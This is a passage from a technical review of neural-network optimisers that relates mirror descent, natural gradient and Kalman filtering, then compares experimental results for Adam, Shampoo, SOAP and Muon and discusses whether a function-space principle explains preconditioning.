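| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.96 |

The equivalence is exact only when mirror descent uses one set of coordinates and natural gradient descent uses the other. Wibisono and Wilson (2015) explain in *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* that when both methods use the same coordinates, they follow the same continuous path in different discrete steps and agree only when the steps are small.

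In a looser sense, every preconditioned step with a positive-definite B_t is mirror descent. The function ψ_t(θ) = ½θᵀB_tθ has the Bregman divergence ½(θ − θ_t)ᵀB_t(θ − θ_t), which leads to the step −ηB_t⁻¹g_t. Because this holds for any positive-definite B_t, it doesn't show that a particular B_t is a good choice. The function ψ_t also changes whenever B_t does, and a regret bound must account for each change, as AdaGrad's does.

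Raskutti and Mukherjee's theorem uses the same ψ for the whole run, so the metric must be the matrix of second derivatives of some function. The Fisher matrix of a neural network generally is not. In the earlier model with mean ab and variance 1, F has the entries b², ab and a². If these were the second derivatives of a function, the derivative of b² with respect to b would equal the derivative of ab with respect to a, but the first is 2b and the second is b.

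### Efficiency, and infinite losses

For an exponential family, the gradient with respect to θ is m − s(y). Mirror descent with step size 1/k is therefore

m ← m + (1/k)(s(y) − m),

a running average, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. Raskutti and Mukherjee combine their equivalence with Amari's theorem to conclude that mirror descent with these steps reaches the Cramér–Rao bound as the data grow. (They print the bound as ∇²ψ* divided by the number of observations, but it should be the inverse of that matrix.) In the coordinates m the result is even stronger. The average of k independent observations has covariance exactly equal to the bound for every k, not just in the limit.

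An efficient estimate of the mean can still have a terrible expected loss. If a coin lands heads on all of its first k tosses, the running average gives tails a probability of zero, and the KL divergence from the truth is infinite. This happens with positive probability for every k, so the expected excess loss is always infinite. Le Priol, Scieur and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence Rates for the MAP of an Exponential Family*, work out the case of a Gaussian with known mean and unknown variance. The expected excess loss is infinite for one or two observations, and from the third onwards it is at most

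1/(2k) + 2/(k(k − 2)).

These examples bear out Martens's warning that rare but enormous errors can break the step from accurate parameters to a low loss.

The usual fix is to start the average with n₀ imaginary observations, which changes the step size to 1/(n₀ + k). The resulting estimate is the most probable parameter vector under a suitable prior. Le Priol and colleagues show that its expected excess loss is n/(2k) to leading order, where n is the number of parameters. They could not find a general bound for finite k and posed this as an open problem. Existing theorems on mirror descent did not provide one even for a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance. Hendrikx (2024), in *Investigating Variance Definitions for Stochastic Mirror Descent with Relative Smoothness*, partly solves the problem with a bound of order (log k)/k for that Gaussian. The bound has an extra factor of log k, and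 it applies to the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that measures excess loss.

### The natural gradient as Bayesian updating

A Kalman filter maintains a Gaussian distribution over an unknown quantity and updates it after each measurement. The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear models by linearising them around the current estimate. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, uses the extended filter to estimate a model's parameter vector, whose true value is assumed to be constant. The model, which may be a neural network, predicts a mean ŷ for each input, and the outcome follows an exponential-family distribution with that mean.

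Let θ_t be the estimate after t observations and P_t its covariance. With J for the derivatives of ŷ with respect to θ, and R for the covariance of s(y) under the model, the filter computes

K_t = P_{t−1}Jᵀ(JP_{t−1}Jᵀ + R)⁻¹,

P_t = (I − K_tJ)P_{t−1},

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + K_t(s(y_t) − ŷ_t).

This looks nothing like a natural gradient step until we rewrite it in terms of P_t⁻¹, the precision. A standard matrix identity gives P_t⁻¹ = P_{t−1}⁻¹ + JᵀR⁻¹J. In an exponential family, R⁻¹ is the Fisher matrix with respect to the predicted mean, so JᵀR⁻¹J is F_t, the Fisher matrix of the new observation with respect to θ. The same algebra gives K_t = P_tJᵀR⁻¹, and the log-loss gradient is g_t = −JᵀR⁻¹(s(y_t) − ŷ_t). The whole filter is then

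P_t⁻¹ = P_{t−1}⁻¹ + F_t, θ_t = θ_{t−1} − P_t g_t.

Each observation adds its Fisher matrix to the precision. Now let F̄_t = P_t⁻¹/(t + 1) be the average precision per observation, counting the prior as one observation. Substituting gives

F̄_t = (t/(t + 1)) F̄_{t−1} + (1/(t + 1)) F_t,

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − (1/(t + 1)) F̄_t⁻¹ g_t.

This is the online natural gradient with a running estimate of the Fisher matrix. The two algorithms agree at every step, not just in the limit, provided F̄ is updated before θ. The step size falls as 1/t because the precision grows in proportion to the number of observations, so each new observation gets less weight.

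The earlier example of estimating a mean shows the effect of the prior. The model has mean a × t, with a² = 0.1, and the prior on t has variance 1. After 1,000 observations the precision is 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101, so 1/101 of the starting error remains (about 1%), compared with 47% for plain SGD.

Ollivier also translates other settings into Bayesian terms. A constant step size η corresponds to a filter with fading memory, which multiplies the weight of all past observations by 1 − η whenever a new one arrives. With η = 0.01, an observation from 100 rounds ago has 37% of its original weight. This suggests updating the Fisher estimate at the same rate as the parameters, so that both discount the past equally. Fading memory also discounts the prior. Keeping the prior's weight fixed damps F̄ by adding a multiple of the prior's precision to it, and also pulls the parameters towards the prior mean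 at each step. Ollivier leaves testing these suggestions to later work and warns that approximating F may change the best settings.

The equivalence is exact, but the Bayesian interpretation is usually only approximate. The filter computes the true posterior only if the model is linear with Gaussian noise and the prior is Gaussian. For other models, F̄ mixes Fisher matrices from all the parameter vectors visited so far, much as the Online Newton Step mixes old gradients.

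Conversely, Ollivier (2019), in *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space*, proves that if an extended Kalman filter tracking a moving system assumes process noise proportional to its current covariance, it is a natural gradient method whose parameter is the system's whole trajectory. This result does not prove that the filter converges, because successive observations of a moving system are not independent.

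### The filter beside the Online Newton Step

The Kalman filter has a risk bound of the same form as the Online Newton Step's regret bound. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2021), in *Stochastic Online Optimization Using Kalman Recursion*, prove the Kalman filter's bound for generalised linear models, in which the prediction depends on the input x only through θᵀx. Linear and logistic regression are the main examples. Let ℓ′ and ℓ″ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to θᵀx.

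| | Online Newton Step | Kalman filter for a fixed parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the precision | P_t⁻¹ = P_{t−1}⁻¹ + (ℓ′)² xxᵀ | P_t⁻¹ = P_{t−1}⁻¹ + ℓ″ xxᵀ |
| Step | −(1/β)P_t g_t, then back into the allowed set | −P_t g_t |
| Required in advance | bounds on θ, the gradients and the exp-concavity constant α | a starting estimate and covariance |

The empirical Fisher weights each example by the squared first derivative, while the Fisher matrix weights it by the second derivative. The information identity therefore implies that the two precision updates agree on average when the model is correct.

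The risk bound requires independent observations from one fixed distribution, bounded inputs that vary in every direction, and a loss that has a minimum at some θ*. It does not require a correct model. For losses such as the logistic loss, it also requires that near θ* the ratio (ℓ′)²/ℓ″ never exceeds some κ and that ℓ″ varies little, which is a local version of exp-concavity. Finally, the filter must enter a small region around θ* and stay there. During this local phase, the cumulative excess risk over T rounds is, with high probability, at most

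(5/2) nκ log(1 + cT) + a constant,

where c depends on the inputs and the starting covariance. This is of order n log T, like the bound for the Online Newton Step. A separate theorem gives the same order for squared error, with the noise variance and the error of the best linear prediction in place of κ.

Proving that the filter reaches the local phase is harder. In linear regression, the filter is exactly ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the distance from the starting estimate), and known results show that it reaches the local phase in a moderate time. For logistic regression, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger had to modify the filter by imposing a slowly decreasing lower bound on ℓ″. Even then, their bound on the time grows exponentially in 1/ε⁴, where ε is the radius of the region.

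The filter did much better in their simulations than these bounds suggest. In logistic regression with 11 parameters, it estimated θ* more accurately than the Online Newton Step or averaged SGD in every setting, including one with an incorrect model. In the most extreme setting, the Online Newton Step hardly moved because the guaranteed exp-concavity constant was about 10⁻³⁷, and even an optimistic value of about 10⁻¹⁴ made the steps far too short. The floor under ℓ″ made the filter less accurate in that setting, and the paper recommends leaving it out in practice.

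The filter's risk bound has an equally bad constant. For logistic regression, κ grows exponentially with the length of θ* and exceeds 10³³ in the extreme setting. In a milder setting, where θ* is a tenth as long, the leading term of the full bound is still about 75,000 log T. The filter's practical advantage is that it never uses κ to choose its steps.

### Summing the excess loss

Amari's theorem, with its conditions for extending from parameters to loss, gives an expected excess loss of n/(2k) after k observations. Adding this up over T rounds gives

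n/2 + n/4 + … + n/(2T) ≈ (n/2)(log T + 0.58).

An efficient estimator therefore has logarithmic regret, at least when regret is measured against the true parameters and averaged over random data. With ten parameters and 1,000 observations, the total regret is about 37 nats.

A code based on a probability forecast needs −log p nats to encode an outcome that the forecast gave probability p, so total log-loss is the length of the encoded data. Regret is the extra length compared with the best code in the model. Coding theorists call its average over random data redundancy. Jorma Rissanen proved in the 1980s that no code can have a redundancy asymptotically below (n/2) log T, except at a negligible set of parameter values. The leading term of the natural gradient's sum, (n/2) log T, is therefore the best possible.

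Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron found the next term in the 1990s. Under regularity conditions, the smallest redundancy that a code can guarantee for every parameter value in the model is approximately

(n/2) log(T/2πe) + log ∫ √(det F(θ)) dθ.

The integral is the volume of the model when F measures distance, so it does not depend on the parameterisation. For a coin with unknown bias, the integral is π and the guarantee for 1,000 tosses is about 3.2 nats. The best guarantee that holds for every individual sequence of tosses, random or not, is about 3.7 nats. In general, the two guarantees differ by n/2 nats for a model with n parameters, so an adversary makes the best forecaster's guarantee only slightly worse.

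The codes that reach these values are not natural gradient methods. A typical one is a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of many parameter vectors, whereas the natural gradient predicts with a single vector at a time. That restriction matters when the model is wrong. Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, study one-parameter exponential families and a forecaster that plugs in the running average. Its redundancy is

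½ (variance of the data / variance under the model) log T,

up to a constant. If a Poisson model has the right mean, 4, but the data have variance 12, the redundancy is three times Rissanen's value. If every count is exactly 4, it stays bounded. The Bayesian mixture has redundancy ½ log T in the first case. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, show that a better estimator can't fix this. For every common one-parameter family except the coin, there are data distributions for which any forecaster that plugs in a single parameter value does worse than ½ log T at almost every true mean. A small change that moves the forecasts just outside the model is enough to restore the optimal rate.

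### From random data to adversaries and neural networks

For exponential families, the running-average rule has a regret formula that needs no randomness at all. Hendrikx's analysis relies on an identity for single mirror descent steps. For log-loss and step sizes 1/(n₀ + t), summing it makes most terms cancel, and

regret ≤ n₀D_ψ(θ*, θ₁) + Σ (n₀ + t) D_ψ(θ_t, θ_{t+1}).

For a Gaussian with variance 1, each term of the sum is the squared prediction error divided by 2(n₀ + t). If the model is correct, the squared errors average about 1, and the sum is about ½ log T. An opponent who alternates outcomes of 3 and −3 keeps the squared errors near 9, so the regret is about 4.5 log T. The regret still grows logarithmically, but the constant is nine times as large, which is also the ratio of variances in Grünwald and de Rooij's formula. A Bayesian mixture would have a regret of only about ½ log T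 on the same sequence, by predicting with a slightly larger variance.

Outside this simple case, the guarantees for random data and for adversarial data apply to different algorithms. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger's bound for the Kalman filter requires independent observations. The Online Newton Step's guarantee holds for adversarial data, but only with known limits on θ and the gradients. Those limits determine its step size, which was too small to be useful in the logistic simulations.

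The Kalman filter equivalence extends from generalised linear models to neural networks, but the risk bound does not, because its proof assumes that the loss is convex in θ and that the filter settles around a unique point. In the model with mean ab, the filter, like AdaGrad, stays at a = b = 0 if it starts there. From a better starting point, it may reach a good optimum and behave there as the theory for simpler models predicts, but no theorem here guarantees this.

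## What experiments with current optimisers say about whitening

No theorem shows that whitening the gradient speeds up the training of ordinary neural networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all approximately whiten the gradient, but they simplify the calculation in different ways. Controlled comparisons between them help to show which parts of the calculation matter.

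### Four approximations to a whitened gradient

Exact whitening needs C^(−1/2), where C is here the average outer product of one layer's gradient. For a big layer, C is too large to store, so each optimiser assumes it has a simpler structure. As before, Γ is the layer's gradient in matrix form, and Γ̄ is the momentum, here a running average of Γ.

Adam keeps only the diagonal of C. With V for its running average of squared gradients, the step is

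−η Γ̄/√V,

with the root and the division applied entry by entry. This whitens the gradient if its entries are uncorrelated.

Shampoo allows correlations between rows and between columns. With its matrices L and R kept as running averages instead of sums, the step is

−η L^(−p) Γ̄ R^(−p).

The original version has p = ¼. If C is exactly a Kronecker product of a row matrix and a column matrix, p = ½ whitens the gradient up to an overall scale.

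SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates. If the columns of Q_L and Q_R are the eigenvectors of L and R, its step is

−η Q_L Adam(Q_Lᵀ Γ Q_R) Q_Rᵀ.

*Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2025) proves that idealised SOAP and Shampoo with p = ½ take the same step when C is a Kronecker product. In that case, SOAP's rotation removes every correlation between entries, and Adam's diagonal scaling completes the whitening. When C is not a Kronecker product, SOAP can still give each rotated entry its own scale, while Shampoo has only one scale per row and one per column.

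Muon stores no second moments at all. It writes the momentum as Γ̄ = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and takes the step

−η UVᵀ,

which sets every singular value to 1. Since UVᵀ = (Γ̄Γ̄ᵀ)^(−1/2) Γ̄ when Γ̄ has full row rank, Muon whitens a single momentum matrix, using no separate record of how gradients vary between batches. To avoid computing the decomposition, it scales Γ̄ to unit size and repeats the Newton–Schulz iteration

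X ← 3.4445 X − 4.775 XXᵀX + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X,

usually five times. This changes only the singular values. For example, values of 0.995 and 0.1 become about 0.70 and 0.71, and the learning rate absorbs the common factor.

Some of the largest current models are trained with Muon or a variant of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training most modules with Muon, and the embeddings, prediction head and normalisation weights with AdamW. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models that use a variant.

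### Accurate orthogonalisation is not enough

Shampoo's step is also UVᵀ when p = ¼ and there is no averaging over time. This suggests that Shampoo, SOAP and Muon might all work by approximating UVᵀ. If so, the optimiser with the most accurate approximation should train the model best. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (Frans, Abbeel and Levine, 2025) tested this by training a 162-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 2.6 billion tokens. Every run used the same seed and data order, and each optimiser had its learning rate, weight decay and both averaging rates tuned separately.

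Muon equalised the singular values of its step best. Its largest singular value was close to the average, compared with two to three times the average for SOAP and about 12 times for Adam. But SOAP had the lowest validation loss, at 2.939, compared with 2.964 for Muon and 2.982 for Adam. Extra Newton–Schulz iterations did not reduce Muon's loss to SOAP's level. Even when SOAP recomputed its eigenvectors only every 100 steps, its loss was 2.946, still lower than Muon's.

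Frans and colleagues attribute much of the difference to variance adaptation, which means dividing by a running average of squared gradients instead of keeping only the sign. They compared three pairs of optimisers that differ mainly in whether they use it. The pairs include SOAP and SPlus, which replaces SOAP's Adam scaling with signs, and Muon and AdaMuon, which rescales the entries of Muon's step by their past size.

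| Coordinates | Without variance adaptation | With variance adaptation | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries | Signum, 3.006 | Adam, 2.982 | 0.024 |
| Rotated, refreshed every 100 steps | SPlus, 2.962 | SOAP, 2.946 | 0.016 |
| After orthogonalisation | Muon, 2.964 | AdaMuon, 2.950 | 0.014 |

The last reduction is nearly as large as Muon's 0.018 advantage over Adam. The tuning grid was fine enough to resolve differences of about 0.005, but the study covers one architecture at one size.

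These results fit the noise explanation. If m is the running mean of one gradient entry and s its standard deviation, Adam with equal averaging rates takes a step of size

1/√(1 + s²/m²)

times the learning rate. An entry whose noise equals its mean moves at 71% of full speed, and one whose noise is ten times its mean moves at 10%. But s measures variation over successive steps, and an entry also varies when the parameters bounce across a sharply curved valley. Frans and colleagues leave open whether variance adaptation works by responding to random noise or to this oscillation. The second possibility would make it a response to curvature.

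### What averaging over time adds

Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying Shampoo*, write Shampoo's step as Muon's step with a correction on each side:

L^(−p)(Γ̄Γ̄ᵀ)^(1/4) · UVᵀ · (Γ̄ᵀΓ̄)^(1/4)R^(−p).

With p = ¼ and no averaging, both corrections are the identity. Shampoo therefore differs from Muon only because it uses information about how gradients varied over earlier steps.

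The experiments used Llama-style language models, with ten seeds per setting. Every optimiser had its learning rate and averaging rates tuned, and Shampoo also had its ε tuned, the small constant added to L and R before inverting them. The table gives validation perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for each model trained on its standard number of tokens.

| Parameters, batch size | Shampoo, p = ¼ | Shampoo, p = ½ | Muon | AdamW |
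|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million, 64 | 25.84 | 25.20 | 25.89 | 27.09 |
| 320 million, 256 | 25.36 | 25.26 | 25.68 | 27.74 |
| 1.5 billion, 256 | 15.03 | 14.85 | 15.11 | 15.96 |

Shampoo matched or beat Muon everywhere, which agrees with the finding that variance adaptation helps. The comparison between the two powers bears on the regret explanation, because the regret bound for two-sided Shampoo is for p = ¼, whereas the covariance argument leads to p = ½. The power p = ½ did better in all three settings, although in the middle one the difference was no larger than the spread between seeds.

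Another experiment, with a vision transformer and a convolutional network, varied how Shampoo treats parameters that are not matrices. Reshaping them into matrices worked better than flattening them into vectors, although flattening gives the full-matrix version of Adam. If whitening helped simply by approximating C^(−1/2), flattening should have worked better. The result fits better with the regret bounds of Xie and colleagues, in which a larger set of preconditioners can make the guarantee worse.

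### Noise and batch size

Parshakova and colleagues test the noise explanation more directly in language-model experiments. Adam divides by the square root of s² + m², which includes the mean gradient m. Their Centered Adam divides by s alone, as whitening by the gradient covariance requires. On GPT-2-type models with 124 million and 353 million parameters, the two optimisers ended with almost the same loss at every learning rate tested.

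So whitening by the covariance is enough to reproduce Adam's performance at this scale. But the experiment can't show that noise is the reason Adam works, because the two steps are almost identical whenever noise dominates. If s is three times m, the divisors differ by only 5%.

Their second optimiser, MND-Muon, rescales the rows and columns of the gradient by their estimated variances before orthogonalising it. On the 124-million-parameter model it beat Muon in 21 of 24 paired runs. In the main comparison, with three seeds and 2.5 billion tokens, the mean losses were 3.329 for MND-Muon and 3.336 for Muon. NorMuon, which instead rescales each row of the step after orthogonalisation, reached 3.327. Its lead was larger on the larger model, where the losses from one seed each were 3.007 for NorMuon, 3.014 for MND-Muon and 3.017 for Muon. Accounting for variance therefore helped Muon, but MND-Muon,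 which is derived from an explicit noise model, did no better than NorMuon's simpler correction.

The advantage of both methods over Muon shrank as the batch size grew. The noise explanation predicts this, because larger batches have less noise.

Muon's advantage over AdamW instead grows with batch size. In Eschenhagen and colleagues' experiments, it rose from 0.045 to 0.077 nats when the batch size increased from 64 to 256. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. AdamW deteriorated as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP remained efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Larger batches reduce noise, so better handling of noise is unlikely to explain Muon's growing advantage. The curvature explanation fits better, and the nearly exact Gauss-Newton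 method described earlier also gained most with large batches.

There is also a theoretical reason to separate Muon's benefit from noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise has the same variance in every entry and is much larger than the mean gradient, Muon's average step is a constant multiple of the mean gradient, so on average Muon moves like SGD with a different learning rate. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) obtains the same limit near a minimum. This is consistent with the noise argument, under which equal noise in every direction requires no rescaling.

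Real gradient noise is uneven, partly because some kinds of example are rare. Chen and colleagues analyse a linear model that learns two associations, the rarer of which appears with probability p. Without momentum, Muon learns both at the same long-run rate only if the batch size exceeds

log 2 / (−log(1 − p)),

which is about 69 for p = 1%. With batches of ten, the frequent association improves about nine times as fast as the rare one. Muon's benefit here resembles AdaGrad's advantage on rare features, but AdaGrad accumulates its statistics across rounds, whereas Muon without momentum needs the rare example to appear in the batch.

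### Curvature along Muon's directions

Equal singular values can also limit the harm from sharp curvature. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) includes a quadratic model in which the curvature along Muon's step is the plain average over all singular directions. If one direction in 100 has curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 1, that average is about 2. A gradient step can put most of its length into the high-curvature direction, which brings the curvature along the step close to 100.

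Equal steps may still be too long in the steep directions. Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026), in *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature*, tested this on a language model with 124 million parameters. They sorted the singular directions of Muon's momentum into six groups by size. For each group, they used held-out text to estimate the slope and curvature of the loss along that part of the step. From these they calculated the factor by which to scale that part to minimise a quadratic model of the loss. Muon's equal steps would be right if this factor were the same for every group.

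Instead, the factor was 48 times as large for the weakest group as for the strongest in mid-training, and 38 times as large at the start of the cooldown, the final phase, when the learning rate falls. In mid-training, the top group's curvature was 29 times that of the next group, but its slope was only nine times as large. Halving the step along the top eight directions, with the overall length kept the same, gave a loss 0.0044 nats lower than Muon's after one mid-training step. By the end of the cooldown, this change no longer helped.

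Sengupta and colleagues then trained with a step proportional to σ^(−1/4) along each direction during the cooldown, where σ is that direction's singular value. This lowered the final loss by 0.012 nats, averaged over three seeds. The step is proportional to σ in gradient descent and constant in Muon, which uses the square root of the inverse of Γ̄Γ̄ᵀ. Using the full inverse would make the step proportional to 1/σ, so an exponent of −1/4 is a quarter of the way from Muon to the full inverse.

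The result supports the curvature explanation and suggests that the square root, which AdaGrad's regret bound supports for general convex losses, corrects too little here. But it is far from enough to justify the full inverse. Under the quadratic model, with the overall step length fixed, length shifts from the strongest directions to the middle of the spectrum, and little goes to the weakest. The measurements were also made alongside the first training tests, so they did not predict the outcome.

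### Why the rankings disagree

Lu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for SOAP over Adam. On a 12-million-parameter network that colours grey images, SOAP and Adam tied, and Shampoo did worse. On a 10.6-million-parameter language model trained on the works of Shakespeare, SOAP and Shampoo reached a low loss faster than AdamW, but the final losses were similar, at 1.463 for AdamW, 1.465 for SOAP and 1.460 for Shampoo. The text has only 1.1 million characters, about one for every ten parameters, so the final validation loss may depend more on overfitting than on optimisation speed. The study is weak evidence about large models, which train on far more data than they can memorise.

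Shampoo's results vary most between studies. Parshakova and colleagues found that the official implementation reached a loss of 3.501 on the smaller model, much worse than AdamW's 3.381. Eschenhagen and colleagues found Shampoo clearly better than AdamW, but they recomputed the preconditioner at every step and tuned ε. With ε at its default value, Shampoo with p = ¼ went from slightly better than Muon to slightly worse.

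Out-of-date preconditioners also made SOAP unstable. The reference implementation recomputes the eigenvectors about every ten steps, without including the current gradient. Khona and colleagues found that this caused oscillations in a 621-million-parameter model and made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge. Recomputing the eigenvectors at every step, with the current gradient included, removed the instability. AdaGrad's regret analysis likewise assumes a preconditioner that includes the current gradient. With this change and a better covariance estimate, SOAP finished slightly ahead of Muon. The comparison matched the size of the optimisers' updates instead of tuning each learning rate separately, so this small lead is not decisive.

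Another source of disagreement is how the software stores the attention weights. Many implementations stack the query, key and value matrices into one tall matrix, and orthogonalising a tall matrix can give its rows steps of very different sizes. When Sengupta and colleagues orthogonalised the three matrices separately, the loss fell by 0.025 nats and NorMuon's advantage over Muon shrank from 0.015 to 0.004. So most of NorMuon's original gain had come from correcting the uneven rows, which has little to do with gradient noise. AdaMuon's gain of 0.014 in the experiments of Frans and colleagues may partly have the same source.

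Finer splits give conflicting results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a separate Muon update for each attention head beats the ordinary version, while Sengupta and colleagues found that splitting by head did worse than splitting by query, key and value.

The value of accurate orthogonalisation is also uncertain. At a batch size of 256, Eschenhagen and colleagues obtained a perplexity of 25.68 with an exact decomposition and 26.08 with Newton–Schulz. Khona and colleagues saw a slight gain from the exact version, and Sengupta and colleagues saw none. In *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026), the loss of a small GPT-2 model was 3.373 with one orthogonalisation iteration, 3.281 with four, and slightly higher with five. Rough orthogonalisation seems to give most of the benefit.

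Matrix-based methods still outperform AdamW on larger models, but by less. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, summarises Wen and colleagues' comparison of ten optimisers, in which matrix-based methods used data up to 1.4 times as efficiently as AdamW on small models but only about 1.1 times as efficiently at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon did best in that comparison when training was short, but SOAP could overtake it when training was long.

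*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) gives a more recent comparison at three sizes. The table shows validation losses.

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | AdaMuon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.311 | 3.305 |
| 350 million | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.992 | 2.983 |
| 760 million | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.799 | 2.791 |

The order matches that of Frans and colleagues, although AdaMuon's lead over Muon is at most half as large as the one they found. SOAP leads, but at the largest size each of its steps took twice as long as a Muon step, and it stored nine times as much optimiser data.

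Outside language modelling, Muon sometimes does worse than AdamW. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW on a small language model but lost to it on a small vision transformer. *Beyond Adam* (2026) compares optimisers for networks that predict the forces between atoms. Muon beat AdamW on a solid made of several elements but did consistently worse on liquid water, while SOAP beat AdamW on both.

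## Whether one function-space principle covers all four arguments

These optimisers use different matrices and different powers of them, and the arguments for preconditioning differ just as much. The function-space principle offers one explanation for all of them, which is that the cost of a step should be the change it makes to the model's predictions. To cover all four arguments, the principle needs three premises:

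- Each method is steepest descent under some measure of distance between parameter vectors.
- That measure reflects how much the function changes.
- The method's benefits follow from measuring steps this way.

Benjamin and colleagues claim only that whitening makes parameter distance a better proxy for function distance. One of their experiments shows that plain parameter distance can be a poor proxy. They trained a convolutional network from three random starting points on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The parameters started far apart and moved further apart, while the functions started nearly the same, followed similar paths early in training, and separated only later.

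### The reparameterisation test

If a method responds only to changes in the function, its path through the set of functions should not depend on the choice of parameters. Linear changes are enough for a first test. Write θ = Aφ, where A is any invertible matrix. The gradient with respect to φ is Aᵀg, so a matrix M that averages outer products of gradients becomes AᵀMA. A method that multiplies the gradient by M^(−p) then changes φ by −η(AᵀMA)^(−p)Aᵀg, which changes θ by

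−ηA(AᵀMA)^(−p)Aᵀg.

The method passes if this equals −ηM^(−p)g for every A. With p = 1, the factors of A cancel, so the inverses of the Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher both pass. With p = ½, choosing A = M^(−1/2) turns AᵀMA into the identity. The step in θ is then −ηM⁻¹g instead of −ηM^(−1/2)g, so the inverse square root fails. If M = F, the inverse square root gives the natural gradient step in the new coordinates but a different step in the original ones.

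With a single parameter, A is a number a, and the change of units multiplies the step in θ by

a^(2−2p).

This factor is a² for gradient descent, a for the inverse square root and 1 for the full inverse. Setting a = 60 gives the factors in the earlier example of minutes and seconds.

AdaGrad and Adam fail because of their square roots. Rotating the parameters does not affect full-matrix AdaGrad, but it does affect Adam, which uses only the diagonal. *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that Adam would transform correctly under changes to individual parameters without the square root.

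Shampoo with p = ¼ behaves like the inverse square root when the units of a whole weight matrix change. With p = ½ on each side, it satisfies the principle under such a uniform change but not when the units of a single row change. If the gradients of different rows are uncorrelated, changing one row's units by a factor of 60 makes that row move 60 times as far relative to the others. AdaGrad, Adam and Shampoo therefore do not satisfy the strict principle.

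The reasons for the root have little to do with function space. According to *Studying K-FAC Heuristics by Viewing Adam through a Second-Order Lens* (2023), the only motive for the root in the original Adam paper was to be "conservative". AdaGrad's regret analysis derives the root, but from a bound that contains the Euclidean distance to the best parameters. In *AdaFisher* (2024), removing the root improved the performance and stability of both Adam and the method the paper introduces. Adam without the root learned properly only with an extra factor proportional to the batch size, which is consistent with the correction Lin and colleagues derived.

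Benjamin and colleagues also write that whitening the gradients makes SGD more similar to the natural gradient. In the two-parameter example, whitening brings the condition number closer to that of the natural gradient, but the first step's cosine similarity to the natural gradient rises only from 0.63 to 0.64.

Passing the linear test does not prove that a method measures changes in the function. Newton's method passes too, as *Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models* (2023) notes, although its matrix describes the curvature of the loss. The empirical Fisher assigns a step d the squared length

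E_data[(gᵀd)²],

which is, to first order, the average squared change in the loss on each example. With squared error, if the model fits an example exactly, g is zero there and the prediction can move at no cost.

Invariance is harder to achieve under nonlinear changes of parameters. The Online Newton Step uses the full inverse of a sum of past gradient products, but each gradient comes from a different point, where a nonlinear change has a different matrix of derivatives, so the sum does not transform correctly even for tiny steps. The exact natural gradient is invariant to first order in the step size. *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) shows that K-FAC is invariant for steps of any size, but only under affine changes to the inputs and outputs of each layer. That guarantee does not cover shuffling the entries of a weight matrix, which leaves the exact natural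 gradient unaffected.

### The triviality objection

A method that fails this test can still be steepest descent under some metric, because every positive-definite matrix defines one. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show how little this description rules out. Let u be any update and y = −∇L. If yᵀu > 0, a small enough step along u lowers the loss. Now define

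M = yyᵀ/(yᵀu) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to u. Multiplying M by u removes every term in the sum and leaves Mu = y, so

u = −M⁻¹∇L.

M is also positive definite, because any vector perpendicular to every uᵢ is a multiple of u, and u is not perpendicular to y. Shoji and colleagues prove that every metric that produces the update u has this form.

For example, suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and a rule moves the parameters by (−1, 5), five times as far sideways as downhill. The matrix with rows (26, 5) and (5, 1) is positive definite and maps (−1, 5) to (−1, 0), the negative gradient. The rule is therefore steepest descent under that metric, but we constructed the metric to fit the rule's step.

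The construction extends to random updates, to discrete updates with small enough steps, and to rules that lower the loss only on average over time. Shoji and colleagues apply it to feedback alignment, which replaces the weights in a network's backward pass with fixed random ones. They conclude that effective learning rules "belong to the class of natural gradient algorithms", but they call a gradient "natural" under any positive-definite metric, even one unrelated to the Fisher matrix.

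A limit on the metric's condition number would give the claim some content. If ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient, the smallest possible condition number is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

This is 3 at 30 degrees, about 14 at 60 degrees, about 13,000 at 89 degrees, and about 102 for the sideways rule above. Such a limit excludes updates that are almost perpendicular to the gradient, but it doesn't connect the metric to the function.

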